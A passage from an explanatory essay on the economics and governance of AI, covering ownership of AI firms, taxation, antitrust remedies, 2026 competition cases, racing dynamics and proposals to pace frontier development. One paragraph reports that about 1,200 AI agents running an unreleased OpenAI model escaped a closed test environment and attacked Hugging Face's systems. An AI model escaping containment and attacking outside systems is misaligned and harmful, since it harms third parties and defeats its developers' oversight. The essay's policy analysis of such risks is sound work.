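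The people without shares could instead work for one another, growing food and building houses without being hired by the hundred owners. They would need land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated firms would outbid them. This may take a long time. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that only about 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources. A separate human economy could therefore keep people alive for a while, but they would have no say over the automated one.

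### Who owns AI companies, and who controls them

If the ten million people each owned a few shares, they would receive some of the firms' profits. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) recommends spreading ownership this way. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The government can spend 3% of that each year, about $9,000 per person, without running the fund down, as long as the investments earn at least 3% after inflation.

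Americans are a long way from such an arrangement. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. The average household in the top group therefore has about this many times as much as the average one in the bottom half:

(54/1) / (1/50) = 2,700

About 42% of Americans own no shares. Most people cannot buy shares in private companies, which accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now account for 19%. When OpenAI, one of these private companies, restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI has sold more shares since then.

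Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, but buyers will get almost no control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If every adult in America bought an equal number of the other shares, they would share in the profits, but together they could not outvote the founders.

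The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would make them much less rich but wouldn't reduce their power within the company, because they can keep that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it. This structure could stop shareholders from demanding profit at the expense of safety, and the trustees have less to gain personally than ordinary directors. But neither customers nor citizens can remove the trustees or the founders. Broad share ownership could make people richer without giving them any say, unless the shares carried enough votes and the owners could organise to use them.

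### Taxes and votes

A government could tax the hundred owners and pay everyone else an income. Trammell and Patel think this should be easier in one respect than redistribution is now, because high taxes could not discourage people from working if nobody's work were needed. But they expect owners to move their investments abroad more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, reinvests all the returns, and loses nothing to wear and tear. One country raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. The other country has twice as much of the capital when the total has grown by half:

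at a return of 5% a year: *t* = ln 1.5 / ln 1.05 ≈ 8.3 years

at a return of 100% a year: *t* = ln 1.5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.6 years

Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a tax, though they expect this to be very difficult. A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer had to fear their sanctions.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that this scheme would also make citizens depend on the government for nearly everything they had. Someone who criticised an official could lose an income that no employer would replace. A law guaranteeing every citizen the same unconditional payment would reduce this danger, but only if courts and voters could stop the government from changing it.

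People can vote without earning a wage, and retired people show that a group can have political power without being needed at work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, make up about a third of American federal spending. This is good evidence that votes can protect people who no longer produce anything, but it is not conclusive, because today's workers expect to retire too, and the government still needs those workers.

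Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might also keep some power because they could do damage, for instance with AI-designed weapons. A reader who contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment* commented on the essay that biological weapons mainly threaten humans, so a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them. If the threat did work, the government would also have a reason to keep its population small or closely watched. The objection is convincing, so elections, courts and the right to organise are much safer protections.

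### Whether many firms restrain a state

The ten million people need a government strong enough to tax the owners, but such a government could also endanger everyone. Hayek and Friedman hoped that independent businesses would limit the state. China shows that having many private businesses is not enough to do this. Chinese officials often say that private companies provide more than 60% of GDP and 80% of urban jobs. China's internet companies also competed hard with one another, and several were among the most valuable in the world.

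In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, they halted what would have been the largest stock market launch ever, by Ant Group, a payments company he controlled. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling through its rivals, and Alibaba accepted the penalty without going to court. Regulators also removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, and the government ordered companies that taught school subjects to become nonprofits. Alibaba and its competitor Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

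Some of these measures had good reasons, and merchants gained when Alibaba's restrictions on them ended. But the companies had no independent court, free press or opposition party to turn to. The government became friendlier when growth slowed and youth unemployment exceeded 20%. It needed the companies' output and jobs, which gave them some influence. In a fully automated economy, a government would not need young people's work, though it might still need the companies.

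Apple's dispute with the American government in 2016 ended differently. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's security. Apple refused publicly and challenged the order in court, and competitors including Google and Microsoft supported Apple. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case.

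Apple could do this because its executives could criticise the FBI without fear of arrest and because the courts might rule against the government. Support from rivals helped, but it would have helped much less without these protections. The government dropped the case because another company had found a way into the phone, so it did not lose completely.

Having many firms can therefore help a government as well as restrain it. Suppose each AI company independently has an 80% chance of refusing an improper request. If the government needs only one company to agree, the chance that they all refuse is:

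with five companies: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

with twenty companies: 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

The result reverses when the government needs every company to cooperate, for example to cut a critic off from all AI services. If five companies decide independently, as in the applicant example, the chance that all five turn the critic away is only about 1 in 3,000, and with twenty companies it is practically zero. More firms therefore make it harder for a government to shut someone out, but easier for it to buy something that most firms would refuse to sell. Today a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs many soldiers to obey, but with an automated army it might need only one willing supplier.

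## Policies for keeping many firms in the market, and their costs in safety

Keeping many AI firms in business would leave customers with alternatives and make it harder for one company to outgrow the rest, though it would not give anyone a vote or an income. Governments can use several policies to keep firms in the market, each of which addresses a different bottleneck.

### Which bottleneck each policy addresses

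| Policy | Bottleneck it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Leaders buying potential rivals or routes to customers | Companies that grow without buying anyone |
| Limits on cross-holdings | Cloud and chip companies owning parts of developers they compete with | Supply contracts between the same companies |
| Separation of layers | Owners of chips, data centres or models favouring their own products | Dominance within one layer |
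| Duties to serve rivals on equal terms | Suppliers cutting off customers who compete with them | High prices that every customer pays |
| Interoperability and data portability | The cost of switching to another assistant or model | The number of companies worth switching to |
| Public computing capacity | Scarce and expensive computing power | Dependence on chipmakers |
| Open weights | Access that a developer can withdraw | The next model, and the hardware to run this one |

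Some of these policies do less than they seem to. In an earlier example, a cloud company owned 15% of a rival developer and also rented it computers, so winning a $10 customer from that rival was worth only $4.50. If a regulator made the company sell its shares, winning the customer would be worth:

10 − 4 = 6 dollars

The rental contract would still cost it $4, and the developer would have lost an investor.

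A supplier can also satisfy a duty of equal treatment and still undercut its rivals. The contract-checking startup paid $40 per customer for a model that cost its supplier $10 to run. Suppose the supplier's own contract-checking business has to pay $40 too. That payment only moves money from one part of the company to another, so the supplier can still sell the software for $80, a price at which the startup loses $5. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the price of the model or separate the two businesses.

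Separation can raise prices if both layers are monopolies, a problem that Akimitsu traces to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler. Suppose customers buy *Q* units at a price of 10 − *Q* dollars, and each unit costs $2 to make. One company that owned both layers would sell 4 units at $6. If a separate monopolist sells the application and pays *w* for the model, it sells (10 − *w*)/2 units. The model's owner then earns:

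(*w* − 2)(10 − *w*)/2

This is highest when *w* is 6, so customers buy only 2 units and pay $8. Strong competition in either layer would bring the price back to $6.

Public computing centres can help university researchers and small developers, but training a frontier model is expensive. If one costs $3.8 billion to train, a budget of $1 billion a year would pay for about one every four years. Officials would also decide who could use the computers, which would give the government some of the power that cloud companies have now.

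None of these policies does much about the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, many of which are abroad. Akimitsu finds that industrial policy could do more, because the concentration in minerals is mainly in refining, not in the deposits. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Governments could pay for refineries outside China, but these would take years to build and might never match China's prices.

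### What happened when the government opened up AT&T

The American government tried two of these remedies on AT&T, with different results. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network and bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the government sued it for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The 1956 settlement opened AT&T's patents and barred it from industries outside telecommunications, but did not break up the company.

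In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and co-authors measured the settlement's effects by comparing how often later inventors cited AT&T's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the settlement did not affect. Corrigan reports their estimate that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, with small and medium-sized companies responsible for much of the new patenting. They found no effect within telecommunications. A company could now use AT&T's patents to design a better telephone switch, but the main customer for switches was still AT&T.

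The second remedy addressed that bottleneck. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a settlement in another antitrust case, but kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The local companies, regrouped into seven regional ones, had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, so customers of AT&T's rivals no longer had to dial many extra digits. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about half by the mid-1990s. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer estimated that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell system.

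But the break-up left the local monopolies in place, and later mergers undid much of it. One of the seven regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. By contrast, many of the electricity holding companies that Congress broke up after 1935 stayed apart for decades, because the same law restricted new combinations. AT&T's monopoly also had a benefit. Corrigan suggests that without its profits, AT&T might have pushed Bell Labs, its research arm, to give up basic science for work that paid off sooner.

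An order to release the weights of older AI models would resemble AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement, which required the company to license its existing patents. Hospitals and manufacturers could build on those models, but a company that wanted to train a frontier model would still need chips, data centres and customers. Separating cloud companies from model developers would be closer to the 1984 breakup of AT&T, and would probably help new developers more if the cloud companies also had to serve everyone on equal terms.

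### Competition cases in December 2026

European regulators have gone furthest, issuing binding orders on how AI assistants reach their users. On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta broke competition law by excluding them. Meta had offered them access for a fee, but the Commission's competition chief said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free.

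In July the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android phones that its own Gemini has. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), the order covers 11 features, and Google must open most of them by August 2027. Assistants will need a certificate to use five of the features, such as operating other apps. Any app may use the other six, including continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, with the phone owner's consent. A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data, for a fee based on cost, with competitors, including chatbots that search the web.

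These orders could make it much easier to switch assistants, but an assistant that can read someone's screen and draft their email could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or badly protected. Google says the rules could weaken privacy and security for millions of Europeans. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple has withheld its new Siri AI from the European Union because of similar rules, which leaves Europeans with one fewer assistant for now. The dangers are real, though both companies have a commercial reason to stress them.

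The largest pending merger is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important channel for distributing AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department is also investigating Nvidia's sales practices and whether the company has pressured customers. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers.

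The Hugging Face deal may be too small for the usual European review. The Commission normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the startup Run:ai in 2024 only because Italy asked it to. Nvidia challenged that review, and a European court is due to rule on 16 December. If Nvidia wins, European regulators may find it harder to examine purchases of small companies that could become important.

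The American FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses chip designs to companies it competes with. The FTC's 2025 report on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers did not call the deals illegal. After Google lost the search case, a court in 2025 banned certain exclusive distribution deals and ordered the company to share some data, according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety*.

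Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has mostly monitored the AI industry without intervening. According to Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, the authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six technology companies, but had taken no formal action over AI chips by December 2025. It reviewed several partnerships under its merger rules, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and blocked none. In October 2025 it gave itself the power to set rules for Google's search business, including AI-written answers but not the Gemini assistant.

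### Whether safety laws spare startups

Governments can also reduce competition unintentionally, by passing safety laws that only large companies can afford to follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely avoid this. Their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also called for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier.

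California has some lighter duties for smaller frontier developers, such as reporting serious incidents, but only if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs at 40% of capacity, would need this long:

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. Very few startups raise that much, so hardly any could reach the threshold. Startups that only rent models do not train anything at this scale.

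Under the revenue threshold, however, a developer with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could build a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties. Lawmakers could close this gap with a threshold based on spending.

Stricter rules could be much harder on small developers than on large ones. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has hired Accenture to do this for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate but would be 40% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales. A smaller company would probably need fewer evaluators, but the number probably wouldn't fall in proportion to its revenue.

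### More rivals, more danger

The most serious objection to all these policies is that more developers could make AI more dangerous. Companies in a race may cut back on safety testing because they expect competitors to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that none can do so alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI if necessary.

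A simple model shows how the number of competitors matters. Suppose *n* equal developers are racing for a prize. If all are careful, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A developer that skips safety tests works twice as fast, which raises its chance to 2/(*n* + 1). But if it wins, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. Skipping the tests pays when:

2(1 − *d*)/(*n* + 1) > 1/*n*, or *d* < (*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

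In a simple model, a developer with no rivals never gains by skipping tests. With two developers, each gains by skipping them if the chance of disaster is below 25%. That limit rises to 40% with five developers and 47.5% with twenty. The second developer therefore adds more to the danger than the sixth through twentieth combined. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that extra teams usually increase the danger.

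The result also depends on how much developers fear a disaster. If a developer would lose the prize plus nine times its value in a disaster, each of these limits falls to a tenth of its size, which is 4% with five developers. Convincing developers that the danger is real could therefore make them more careful than removing most of their competitors would.

Misuse and accidents become more likely with more developers, even without a race. If each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a model that helps people build weapons, the chance that at least one does so is:

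with three developers: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

with twenty developers: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Open-weight models add to this problem, because people can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the models after release. Inspectors would also have to examine twenty companies instead of three.

But a large, well-funded developer can still be unsafe. During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a closed environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during such a test. OpenAI was under competitive pressure at the time, so the incident is also consistent with the argument about racing.

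### One project or several

Some people conclude that only one organisation should build the most powerful AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium to do this, with a worldwide ban on similar work elsewhere. Others prefer one project run or supervised by the American government and its allies.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how this second option and having several Western projects would affect racing, security and power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can do.

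A single project would end the race among Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson were unsure how it would affect the race with China. China's government might respond to a large American project by speeding up its own. The gain could also be modest. In the simple model, if five Western developers and one Chinese developer became two national projects, the highest chance of disaster at which a developer would still benefit from skipping tests would fall from about 42% to 25%.

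It was also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. Governments could help protect one project better than five, and spies would have fewer places to attack. But the project would be a more valuable target, and an adversary might steal everything by breaking into it.

Hadshar and Davidson found that having one AI project instead of several would make the clearest difference to how concentrated power became. A single project would have no Western competitor to limit its prices, offer an alternative to people it turned away or notice that it was misusing its models. If the government ran it, the same officials could control the army and the most capable AI. Mainly for this reason, they tentatively concluded that combining the projects would be a mistake. They also thought people should put more effort into making either arrangement safer than into bringing about a single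 project.

This conclusion fits the argument that a government with an automated army might need only one willing supplier. Under a single project, that supplier would belong to the government. The case for a single project would be stronger if courts, legislators and foreign allies could all inspect it and stop it, but they would need these powers before it gained a decisive lead.

### Spreading defences along with capability

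In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, which he called "d/acc", for "defensive acceleration". He presented this as an alternative to both a dangerous free-for-all and a central authority that protects everyone. His examples include better ventilation and faster vaccines against pandemics, software mathematically proven to be secure, and tools that help people check what they read online. If people can protect themselves, they have less reason to give a powerful state or company control in exchange for safety.

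In *Balance of Power* (2025), Buterin argued that governments should prevent domination by spreading technological capability more widely, through policies such as making products work with those of competitors. He argued that they should also spread defences, so that this capability is less dangerous.

Defence has to improve a great deal for this to work. The number of successful attacks in a year is:

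groups able to attack × attempts per group × share of attempts that succeed

If the number of groups rises from 10 to 1,000 and each is as likely to attack as before, the share of attacks that succeed must fall by a factor of 100 to keep the damage constant. That may be possible in cybersecurity, where one repair can protect every computer that runs the same program. It would be harder in biology, because people have to install filters, take vaccines and buy protective equipment.

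Defenders may also need the best models before attackers get them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a group of companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in critical software. This may be good for security, but companies outside the group get neither the protection nor a chance to work with the model. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate antitrust law.

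Buterin also accepts that defence might not improve fast enough. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he favoured legal liability for harm and, if that was too weak, a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Chips could require regular authorisation from several international bodies, which would be able to stop all the chips at once but not a single customer's. The bodies could then pause AI without choosing who gets ahead.

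### What the developers asked for

Amodei's request for antitrust relief was part of a plan he published on 12 September 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies first to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested in a footnote that the second step might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

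The request grew out of an existing lack of cooperation between leading developers. Just Security reports that their employees often blame this on company lawyers' fear of antitrust law. In December 2024, American authorities withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together, and had not issued replacements by autumn 2026.

Under antitrust law, American courts condemn agreements between competitors that serve only to restrict output, without considering their benefits, but weigh the effects on competition when the restriction is part of a genuine joint project. The law firm Holland & Knight expects that an agreement to slow AI development could fall into the first group, while companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables would face much less legal risk.

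Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978.

Critics call the proposed agreement a cartel because the developers would benefit from it even if nobody fixed prices. In the earlier example with four developers, each earns a margin of $9.6 billion a year but spends $10 billion to stay at the frontier. If they agree to halve that spending for the sake of safety, each makes a profit of:

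9.6 − 5 = 4.6 billion dollars

The American Conservative argues that the plan would also burden newcomers with expensive rules and might restrict open models, which compete with Anthropic's. Jonathan Kanter, a former Justice Department antitrust chief, objected that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. An opinion article on the request in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit.

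The same example also shows how a slowdown could help competition. If staying at the frontier cost half as much, the market could support more developers, provided newcomers could join on the same terms. The critics are right that the leaders would profit, but the rules for newcomers would determine whether a slowdown also kept out rivals.

### Designs that avoid a cartel

The simplest option is official guidance on what companies may share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that similar guidance could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models or attempts to misuse them, but might not cover the pace of development or release dates. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it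 would object to a plan.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance of this kind to an exemption. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that excluded competitors. But guidance binds only the agencies, so customers and competitors can still sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow development.

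Congress could protect companies from such lawsuits with a narrow exemption, which Lawfare suggests modelling on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information. The law could reduce the risk of a cartel by excluding discussions of prices and customers, admitting small developers, requiring officials to attend meetings and expiring after a few years. Koenig reports that AI companies had instead approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

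A government could also set the limits itself after public talks with developers of all sizes, so competitors would not have to agree on anything. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, described four ways to get developers to pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily, agree to pause together, or use the same auditor, or the law could require them to test their models and pause. The legal requirement avoids most of the antitrust problem.

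In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would require independent testing and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that audits would stop a company determined to evade them.

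A waiting period could also limit how far a leading company pulls ahead. Suppose AI lets the leader build each new model in one month, while its rival needs ten. If both must wait three months before using a new model to build the next, each cycle takes the leader four months and the rival thirteen. The leader would then produce about three models for each of the rival's, instead of ten.

This works only if someone can check what happens inside the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside each company could tell the difference, but American law could not make a Chinese company admit them.
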